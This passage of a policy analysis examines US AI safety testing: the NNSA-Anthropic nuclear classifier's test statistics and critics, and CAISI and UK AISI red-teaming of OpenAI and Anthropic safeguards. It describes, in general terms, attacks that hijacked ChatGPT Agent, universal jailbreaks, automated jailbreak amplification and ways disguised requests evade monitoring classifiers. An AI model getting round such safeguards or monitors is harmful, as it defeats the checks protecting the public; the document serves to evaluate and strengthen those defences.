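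Government capacity is another difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, that a testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI cannot keep up with new models, the requirement will either delay releases for no good reason or become a formality. The institute also questioned a plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, suggesting that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

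CAISI was poorly equipped for such a job in 2025. According to Egan and colleagues, it received between $10 million and $20 million that fiscal year, while its British counterpart was due to get $88 million the following year. They recommended $59.2 million a year. The top salary in the budget line that included CAISI was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. But weak testers are a problem for the voluntary approach too, because a company's willingness to submit a model does not help much if CAISI has too few people to judge it.

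Egan and colleagues also worry about regulating too early, and cite the European Union as a warning. European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2% in 2024. This decline is weak evidence about AI testing laws, because the EU's AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and the researchers say regulation is not the only cause of Europe's difficulties. They find a more encouraging precedent in aviation, where early airline leaders asked for federal safety rules because the public did not trust flying, but they concede that aircraft fail in much more obvious ways than AI does.

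Testing methods are still immature, which is a good argument against writing a fixed pass mark into a statute. It also counts against the MONITOR Act more than the other bills, because a regulator that must approve every advanced model needs defensible grounds for rejecting one. It is much less of a reason not to make developers disclose what they already test or give CAISI access, since Congress could require both and leave the methods to the agency. Doing more tests, on more developers' models, would probably also help the science mature.

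### The objection to the partnerships themselves

The AI Now objection would still apply if all these bills passed. Khlaaf doubts the nuclear classifier on technical grounds. According to an article excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "a magic trick and security theater", because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. The broader objection is about what companies gain by presenting their products as potential weapons.

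Critics see talk of weapons as partly advertising, because a company that warns that its chatbot may help build a bomb is also telling investors and generals how powerful the chatbot is. The public evidence gives this view some support. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI made headlines for activating their strongest safeguards so far, though neither had shown that its model crossed the company's own threshold. NNSA's involvement made the danger seem even more credible, but NNSA published no results that would let readers judge it.

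The critics also object to letting private companies with few legal obligations get close to sensitive government information. This concern seems limited for the classifier, because NNSA kept its secrets, although its list of indicators gave a private company some idea of what weapons specialists look for. The concern is stronger when government staff use a commercial model in their work, because they may enter sensitive material every day.

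By the summer of 2025 this was no longer a remote possibility. In June and July the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of NNSA's weapons laboratories, expanded its staff's access to Claude in July. Anthropic's $1 offer to the government, its advisory council and the nuclear classifier followed in August. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* dates the Pentagon awards to July 14, three days before OpenAI announced its precautionary safeguards for ChatGPT Agent.

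These dates do not prove that anyone shaped a safety finding to win a contract, and the Pentagon awards were small next to the $109.1 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024. But there was a conflict of interest, because Anthropic could present its work with NNSA as proof that Claude was safe enough for national security customers, and NNSA oversaw a laboratory that was one of those customers. In many industries, that would be reason enough to ask for an inspector with no stake in the sale.

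The two groups of critics disagree on what to do about it. Advocates of legal duties would give CAISI and the Energy Department more power to run weapons tests. If the AI Now critics are right, that would write the companies' account of the danger into law and spend public money on preventing an improbable harm. These critics could support strict regulation of AI and still oppose a statute based on CBRN tests. They could also support a ban on selling models to the agencies that test them, a measure that none of the three bills is known to include.

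### Preparing for a capability that may not exist yet

Supporters of the partnerships, and most advocates of legislation, reply that the work is meant to be done before it is needed. Anthropic gave this reason for activating its ASL-3 protections when it did, and it applies to the nuclear classifier too. Even if Claude has no dangerous nuclear knowledge today, a later model might work some of it out from public physics and engineering, and NNSA and Anthropic took more than a year to go from their first tests to a working classifier.

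Egan and colleagues make this argument for AI risks in general. They say that waiting for complete evidence would be "woefully inadequate" for many of these risks because defenses take time to build. Some defenses cannot be added later. For example, once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

They also point out how badly experts have predicted AI progress. In one survey, most specialist virologists expected no AI model to outperform a top virology team on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists and scored higher than 94% of the experts who took the test. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a capability is far away. It is weaker evidence about weapons, since answering questions about a failed experiment is much easier than doing the experiment successfully.

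The need to prepare is a sound reason to build safeguards early, but it can also be used to justify almost any precaution, since the danger may always arrive with the next model. A company can guard against this by saying beforehand which results would lead it to relax a safeguard, and Anthropic at least left open a return to ASL-2. The need to prepare does not answer the complaint about contracts, because a firm can be right to prepare for a future danger and still exaggerate a present one to a customer.

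### The questions of fact in dispute

Supporters of the partnerships, advocates of legal duties and the AI Now critics have different values, but much of their disagreement depends on facts that evidence could settle:

- Can current models, or those likely to follow soon, give a would-be attacker much more help than books and internet searches? If they cannot, the AI Now critics are largely right, and a law built around weapons tests would have the wrong target.
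- Do the safeguards stop people who would otherwise get that help? A classifier may agree with NNSA's labels on every test case and still fail against someone who disguises a request, or may block only information that is easy to find elsewhere.
- Do government test results change what companies release, even when the change is expensive? If companies fix only what is cheap to fix, the case for a legal power over release becomes much stronger.
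- How many serious findings, and how many capable developers, fall outside the agreements? A voluntary system could work well for Anthropic and OpenAI and still miss the model that does the damage.
- Would developers show a regulator less than they show a partner? This is the supporters' best reason for preferring cooperation to law.
- Can anyone without a stake in the partnerships check the results? If so, Congress and the public could test the claims of companies and agencies that have reasons to praise each other's work.
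- Does the cooperation continue when a developer and the government fall out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026? Supporters of a statute expect goodwill to fail at the moment when officials most need information.

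## Whether the nuclear classifier reduces a real risk

The nuclear classifier that NNSA and Anthropic announced in August 2025 is the most concrete safeguard the security channel produced that year, and Anthropic published figures from its testing. But even a perfect classifier reduces risk only if Claude can help with a weapon in ways that books and search engines cannot, somebody tries to get that help, and Anthropic acts on what the classifier finds.

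### From a secure cloud to a list of warning signs

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. In its system cards, it dates a "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024, but in its announcement of the classifier, it wrote that the two had partnered in April. The dates probably refer to different events, an agreement in February and the first tests in April. Anthropic wrote in an early 2025 post that it began working with NNSA and the national laboratories in April 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Axios also reported that the red-teaming started that month.

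Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA staff tested the model in a cloud for Top Secret material. Anthropic's ordinary website would not have been suitable because a weapons specialist can reveal a secret by asking a very precise question or correcting a wrong answer. The agency therefore had to keep its questions and its grading of Claude's answers to itself.

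NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet first. The pilot program ran until February 2025, so the agency also had time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic replaces its models every few months, and a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence that a stronger successor is safe. Around the time the pilot was due to end, the Energy Department invited scientists from several of its laboratories to try the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems from their own research. Anthropic presented this event as an extension of the NNSA work, though the event's main purpose was to assess the model's usefulness for science.

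NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude in April 2024 and continued for about a year before NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard, so work on the classifier would have started in the spring of 2025. By May, Anthropic was writing that NNSA's evaluations informed safety measures the two were developing together.

NNSA then gave Anthropic its list of risk indicators. The journalist Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, reported that the list was controlled but not classified. Access was therefore restricted, but Anthropic's engineers could work with the list without security clearances. It also meant that NNSA could not include classified details. If a measurement is secret, for example, the classifier has to recognize a dangerous conversation from less sensitive signs. This may often be enough, because someone working toward a secret detail would probably ask many related questions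 on the way.

### What the test measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Axios first reported these misses as harmless conversations that the classifier had called harmful, and later corrected its story. A missed prompt could let a weapons project go unnoticed, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or, at worst, brings a student under suspicion.

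Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful prompts, but it follows from the percentages. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong were all harmful ones that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so they made up 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%, of the test. In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones.

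The test was small enough for chance to affect the results. With 220 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%. The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3.7% would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.963^80). By the usual statistical convention, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 3.7%. The true rate could be far lower, but 80 prompts are too few to show it.

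A bigger problem is that the prompts may not have closely resembled real conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that they were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to be unclear, and might pose as a student or spread the project over many questions that each look innocent.

Anthropic and NNSA also revised the classifier after each round of checking. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the final figures came from new prompts. If they came from prompts that had already guided the revisions, they will make the classifier look better than it is. Still, NNSA's part in the test makes the result somewhat more credible, because Anthropic could not have known on its own whether a prompt it considered harmful would worry a weapons specialist.

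### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. The share in real traffic must be tiny, so the same error rates would make a much larger proportion of the flags false. If 10 of a million conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would catch 9 or 10 of the harmful conversations but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The figures of 10 and 0.1% are illustrative assumptions, as Anthropic has published neither.

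The outcome depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The table again assumes 10 harmful conversations and the 94.8% detection rate from the test. The last column shows how many harmless prompts the classifier would have to process without a false flag to establish, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate was no higher than the one shown.

| Assumed false-positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are real | Harmless prompts needed to support the rate |
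|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.03% | About 80 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% | About 3,000 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 49% | About 300,000 |

The headline figure of 96% accuracy is not useful for judging any of this, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be right in 99.999% of the same million conversations without catching anyone.

A thousand false flags are a much less serious problem in a first filter, which only has to reduce a million conversations to a number that a slower, more careful check can handle. They would be a serious problem if each one led to a refusal or a closed account.

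### The classifier on real conversations

Anthropic added the classifier to its other safeguards as an experiment and ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where conversations proved "more complex and surprising" than the artificial conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used a second step, which it calls hierarchical summarization, to review several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the users were discussing current affairs.

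Anthropic did not name the events. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and if Anthropic meant those attacks, the classifier was already running on real traffic within a few months after work on it began. A crisis like this can lead thousands of people to ask about uranium enrichment in the same week, so false positives come in bursts that a single false-positive rate does not capture.

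The second step can solve most of the problem in the worked example, but it also makes the system miss more harmful conversations. If it clears 99% of the false flags and wrongly clears 10% of the real ones, Anthropic's staff would have about 10 false alarms and 8 or 9 real cases to review, which is manageable. But the share of harmful conversations that the whole system catches would fall from 94.8% to about 85%. The 99% and 10% rates are assumptions too. Anthropic described the second step clearing harmless conversations but gave no figure for how often it wrongly clears harmful ones.

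Accounts differ on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Salem (2025) wrote in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic was developing a way to block worrying conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes a tool that monitors conversations and labels them as they happen, but does not mention blocking. If the classifier only monitors, a user may already have an answer by the time anyone reviews the exchange. That delay would matter a great deal if the user could act on the answer the same day. But a nuclear weapon takes years to build and requires material that Claude cannot supply, so a late warning could still be useful if Anthropic closed the account or alerted the government.

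Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the classifier is not the only barrier. In tests on subjects that included biological and other deadly weapons, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.4% of simple requests that clearly broke the company's rules. The classifier can reveal that someone keeps asking after Claude refuses. But it would prevent the most harm by detecting people who have found a way around the refusals, and they are the hardest to imitate with artificial prompts.

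Anthropic's best evidence from real use comes from its own staff. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of its red-teamers entered during routine tests, without knowing that it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, because nobody had written the requests with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts the red-teamers tried or how many the classifier missed. It also did not describe catching an outsider who wanted a weapon, though there may have been none to catch.

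The classifier's effectiveness also depends on the share of traffic it covered, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If it covered a random tenth of conversations, it would catch a single harmful one only about 9% of the time. Over 20 harmful conversations, the chance of at least one flag would rise to about 86%, provided that each conversation's chance of being flagged is independent of the others. Someone who had found a style of question that the classifier misses would be much more likely to go undetected, because it would probably miss all 20 conversations for the same reason.

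### Whether there was anything to prevent

Heidy Khlaaf questions, on technical grounds, what NNSA could have learned from its year of red-teaming. She told Gault that if Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, unhelpful answers do not show that NNSA asked the right questions, because the model may simply have lacked the information.

The reasoning is sound, but NNSA could address the problem in a standard way, by putting the same questions to a model that its laboratories had trained on classified weapons data, inside the secure cloud. If that model gave dangerous answers, harmless answers from Claude would mean much more. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced such a comparison. The objection also assumes that the agency found little of concern in Claude, which outsiders cannot confirm because NNSA's findings are not public.

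Khlaaf concluded that inconclusive results and common nuclear knowledge were a poor basis for a classifier. This part of her case is weaker, because the classifier identifies what a conversation is about, and it can do that whether or not Claude could reveal anything dangerous. NNSA has spent decades looking for signs of secret weapons programs in other countries, and its specialists could have written a useful list of indicators without testing a chatbot. Her argument does establish that a high detection rate is not evidence of danger. Even if the classifier detected every would-be bomb maker who uses Claude, the benefit would be small if Claude could not have helped them.

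Anthropic's description of its training data gives Khlaaf's premise some support. For Claude Opus 4, the company listed public information from the internet, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data it had produced itself. Classified weapons data is not on the list. But a model could also help without secrets, by bringing together public facts scattered across many fields.

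An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Khlaaf that much of the company's safety work, including the classifier, is meant to protect against future risks. This is a reasonable defense of building the classifier, but the spokesperson did not claim in the reply that Claude could help anyone make a nuclear weapon in 2025. Khlaaf also argued that Anthropic had no scientific basis for assuming that its models would develop nuclear abilities without further training on the subject.

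Later results in biology are some evidence against her view. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 5 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences and had to work out what made some score higher than others, then design new ones. The data had never been published, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Its average result was better than those of three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had tried the task. A model can evidently do expert work on a problem whose solution is missing from its training data. But Claude had real measurements to work from, and governments keep the equivalent measurements for weapons design secret.

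Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic to the project than Khlaaf. He told Gault that he wanted Anthropic to explain its risk model in more detail. A risk model sets out who might misuse Claude, at which step, and how much difference Claude's help would make.

Whether the classifier reduces a real risk depends on who is planning an attack and what kind. A government that wants a bomb has its own physicists. As Gault noted, the basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea built nuclear weapons without a chatbot's help. A small group's main difficulty would be obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, takes much less expertise, so an AI model has less to add. Salem listed it among the dangers the classifier was meant to address. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*,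 a page on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also mentions an attack on a site that processes nuclear or radiological materials. A classifier would need to look for different warning signs in each case, and one that is good at recognizing questions about warhead design might miss a plan to steal a radioactive source from a hospital.

Anthropic had published a general risk model in its ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds, but almost all the detail behind them was about biology. Even for biology, Anthropic said in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities would matter to a state weapons program, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Its understanding of nuclear threats is presumably worse, because it runs many of its own biological tests and no nuclear ones.

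That leaves NNSA as the organization best placed to write what Stephenson asked for. It could publish a useful version without revealing anything about weapon design, by stating whether it worries more about states or small groups and whether it expects models to help with design, materials or something else. Without at least that information, outsiders cannot judge whether 94.8% is a good detection rate, because they do not know how much harm the missed 5.2% might cause.

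### Sharing the classifier with other developers

The classifier's effect also depends on other companies, since a person who loses access to Claude can try a competitor's model. Anthropic had promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

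More than a year later, no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or a version of it. The forum's nuclear workstream aims to develop shared threat models, tests and safeguards, and its page links to Axios's report on the classifier but does not name a company that has adopted it. Some developers may have adopted it without saying so. The forum publishes nuclear-related material only after careful review by specialists, because such material could spread or draw attention to dangerous information. But a company could announce that it had such a safeguard without describing how it works, as Anthropic did, and would probably get good publicity for it.

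The spokesperson's "easily" is also doubtful. Anthropic had called the cooperation between a company and a security agency harder than the technical work. Later adopters would have less to do, because NNSA has already written a list it can share. They would still have to get the list, fit a classifier to their own users' conversations and build a second step to handle false flags. If they wanted NNSA to check the result, as it did for Anthropic, they would also need its specialists' time.

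### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's later documents

Anthropic's system cards became longer and more detailed after Claude Opus 4, but the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) repeat the short passage on nuclear and radiological risks almost word for word. Anthropic still left that testing to NNSA and published no results from it, while the same cards describe the biological tests one by one, with scores and thresholds.

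Anthropic then changed the policy behind the tests. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear or radiological ones. Nuclear weapons could still come under a broader threshold for AI systems that greatly speed up research in fields such as energy and weapons development, but Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently look only at research on AI itself. In line with the new policy, the system card for Claude Opus 5, published that July, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risk.

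One possible explanation is that the new policy concentrates on the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A pandemic could do damage on that scale, while a single crude nuclear device probably could not. Another is that Anthropic had come to think an AI model would add little to a nuclear weapons program. Either explanation would be somewhat at odds with the prominence the company gave nuclear risk in August 2025.

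Anthropic may still be running the classifier despite the omission. The company says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that its usage rules deal with other harms. NNSA's role became less certain that spring, when the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

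## Whether voluntary testing changes what developers release

NNSA's work with Anthropic covered one kind of weapon and one company's product. CAISI tests models from several developers for a wider range of dangers, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. CAISI's record is therefore better evidence on whether voluntary testing can change products that companies are eager to sell.

A developer that receives a bad result can repair a safeguard, limit who may use the model, postpone the launch or retrain the model. Repairing a safeguard is usually the easiest option, and almost all the published evidence from 2025 concerns such repairs.

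### How a CAISI evaluation works

An evaluation starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, either before or after its public release. NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model may refuse a question about a pathogen that it could answer, so testers who saw only the finished product might mistake the refusal for inability. Tests on the unprotected version measure what the model can do, while tests on the protected version measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Weak safeguards matter much more when the model can provide dangerous information.

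CAISI divides the work among small teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The cyber team measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, using automated and human-assisted tests. The chemistry and biology team evaluates computational work, such as predicting and designing biological molecules. The agent security team attacks AI agents (models that carry out tasks for a user) to see whether an outsider could take control of them. A frontier assessment team works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations and writes reports and briefings for the rest of the government.

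Getting a reliable result takes time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a bigger budget for CAISI, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it. Testers have to try different set-ups before they can be confident they have seen the model at its best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty. Testers who get a model shortly before launch are therefore likely to underestimate its abilities.

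Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer then decides what to do about the findings, and CAISI cannot delay a launch. NIST's announcement says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in mid-2026 that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

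Companies may also act on a warning to avoid bad publicity. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) suggests that no developer wants to read that it bypassed federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and that this could persuade companies to let CAISI test new models two or three weeks before general release. But fear of bad publicity is weaker when outsiders can't find out what the testers reported, and most of CAISI's results are not public. Two or three weeks is also probably too short to retrain a large model, so a company that received a serious warning then would have to add safeguards, restrict access or miss its launch date.

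### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best public evidence that testing changed products comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the publicly released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

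CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then found a way around those protections with an attack that succeeded about half the time. An attacker can repeat the attack, and three attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success if they were independent (1 − 0.5^3). CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

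OpenAI's repair is clear evidence that a voluntary test changed a product. OpenAI identified the tester, the possible harm and how long it took to respond. Its own testing before launch had evidently missed the flaws. The speed of the repair also supports the argument that partners can work faster than a regulator and a company exchanging formal notices. However, the repair came after release, so customers were using a vulnerable product until then. OpenAI dated the work to July, the month of the launch, but did not say how long the flaws went unfixed.

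The flaws also had nothing to do with weapons. An attacker could have used them against an OpenAI customer, but not to help make a pathogen. By then CAISI had spent more than a year testing OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI mentions this testing in its account but reports no results or changes from it.

### British tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

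The weapons-related changes in the same account came from UK AISI. In May 2025 it began red-teaming the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products for biological harm, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the prototype, and the team attacked it again. The two sides met about once a week until GPT-5 came out that August.

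UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further. It also used the universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring, and it corrected settings that had let harmful material bypass the checks. OpenAI did not say whether every report led to a change.

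UK AISI judged that the safeguards as a whole were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed an ordinary attacker and closed the account, but it had switched off account bans for the testers, who also knew things about the safeguards that an outsider would not. Some of the weaknesses they reported would therefore have been much harder for a criminal to find.

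It is hard to know how many of these problems OpenAI would have found without UK AISI. OpenAI's other testing of the biological safeguards came to more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. Still, UK AISI kept finding faults in a system that many other people were also attacking, which suggests that its combination of biosecurity and AI expertise helped.

### The classifiers guarding Claude

Anthropic's account is more directly about weapons, because the safeguards it discusses are the classifiers the company put on Claude Opus 4 to block help with biological weapons. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of these classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, and kept testing after release.

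Anthropic lists five examples of what the government testers found. One weakness let them get past the classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched it. In other cases the classifiers failed to recognize harmful requests or answers, and Anthropic used the findings to improve detection. The most significant discovery was a universal jailbreak that Anthropic took as a sign of a design fault. The company restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness rather than just blocking that one attack.

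Anthropic also admitted that the work was unfinished. The testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one, and in September the company was still using the result to improve its defenses. Anthropic could have left this out if it had wanted only to advertise its safety work.

Anthropic's redesign is in one way better evidence than OpenAI's quick repair, because rebuilding a safeguard presumably takes far more engineering time. But Anthropic's account is weaker in other ways, because the company did not say when it made the changes, how many weaknesses the testers found or how much harder the new classifiers were to defeat. A useful measure would be how many hours a skilled team needed to find a universal jailbreak before and after the redesign.

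Anthropic also did not say which government's team found what, so it is difficult to judge the American contribution, for which US officials took considerable credit. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a September 25 statement, attributes the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". But in OpenAI's account, all the government testers who worked on the biological safeguards were British. Either CAISI or UK AISI may have found the jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers.

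According to Transformer, OpenAI's published test reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer problems, or it may have concentrated on measuring capabilities instead of attacking safeguards. The US government may also not have wanted its findings published.

### Repairs to safeguards and decisions about release

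The US and British governments did much of the testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported the results and chose which findings to describe. Companies rarely publicize a fault they have decided not to fix. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The two governments confirmed that the work had taken place but added little. Both NIST's statement and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refer readers to the companies' posts for the details.

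Neither company described a release that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a government finding. ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 all reached the public. This does not prove that the tests had no effect on timing. A developer that repairs its safeguards during months of joint work may not need to postpone anything, and it might not disclose a short delay. But these accounts do not show that a developer will give up a launch date when testers advise it. The most demanding response in either account is Anthropic's redesign.

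The changes were to safeguards partly because the companies had asked the testers to attack them, and partly because a developer can often improve safeguards without changing the underlying model. Removing a dangerous ability is harder, since much of the knowledge that helps a legitimate biologist would also help someone making a weapon. Outside testers also see little of how a company makes its models. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

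As models improve, more depends on whether their safeguards hold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AI systems are already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The Star reported that the UK AI Security Institute has found major gaps in the safety of every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026, the institute's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice.

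That result is not directly comparable with the 2025 work, which concerned biology and earlier products, but it suggests that the repairs have to continue with each new model. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix the problems and "actually strengthen their system with us". Both his description and his team's continued ability to get past safeguards fit the 2025 accounts.

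Capability tests could influence a release less visibly, through the thresholds in a company's own safety policy. If a government test showed that a model exceeded a threshold, the policy would in principle require the company to add safeguards or hold the model back, though the company would still interpret both the result and the policy. Anthropic used the two institutes' analysis of chemical risks when it assessed Claude Opus 4, but it decided to add protections because of biological risks.

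In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI also tested Mythos and published its findings six days after the announcement. According to Ball and Frazier, the institute found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. Some people had dismissed Anthropic's decision as a publicity move, and the findings made that view harder to defend. This is the clearest public case of a developer withholding a model over a dangerous-capability finding. However, Anthropic attributed the decision to its own concerns, which the government testers then corroborated, so the case does not show that a company would withhold a model when it disagreed with the testers.

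### From two developers to five

CAISI expanded the arrangement on May 5, 2026, by announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterward and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect its tasks from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding).

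By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The number is hard to interpret because NIST described several kinds of work and did not say how many evaluations took place before a release. One model may also account for several evaluations. Some of the tested models remained unreleased in May, but NIST did not say that CAISI's findings were the reason, and developers often have models that are not ready for sale. Because a count of evaluations only measures activity, the number of serious findings that developers fixed before launch would be much more informative. CAISI could probably publish that number without describing any weakness.

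The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Lutnick's 2025 task list had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so the change could let CAISI use specialists whose questions are secret, as NNSA already did with Claude. Trump's June 2026 order went further for cyber abilities, creating a classified benchmark, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

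Classified tests should give the government a better idea of what a model can do, but they may make it harder for developers to improve it. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent quickly, partly because CAISI could tell it exactly what was wrong. If the details of a finding are secret, engineers without security clearances may get only a general warning. NNSA's shareable list of indicators let Anthropic avoid this problem, but only after a year of testing.

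The timing of the May agreements complicates the claim that companies cooperate purely by choice. The day before they were announced, news broke that the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* says the outlet confirmed the report on the day of the announcement. The companies must have begun negotiating earlier, so the news cannot explain why they signed. But Ball and Frazier, writing the same day, openly told developers that a voluntary system was most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". If companies accept that reasoning, they agree to testing partly because regulation is possible, and they might cooperate less if the government convincingly ruled it out.

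Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements, without explanation, Transformer reported. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Lutnick to ask why.

### CAISI's money and staff

Testing frequent releases from five developers is a lot of work for an organization of CAISI's size. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation, for a total of about $15 million for the year.

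Comparisons with Britain vary because some leave out the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both ratios imply an annual budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million for UK AISI. The Star's figure of £360 million (about $480 million) is the government's total backing for the institute, not a yearly sum.

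CAISI's staff numbers are less certain. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people, and The Star puts UK AISI at roughly 100 employees, which would give CAISI about 30. CAISI's number could be somewhat higher, because DSIT, the British government's technology department, counts more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
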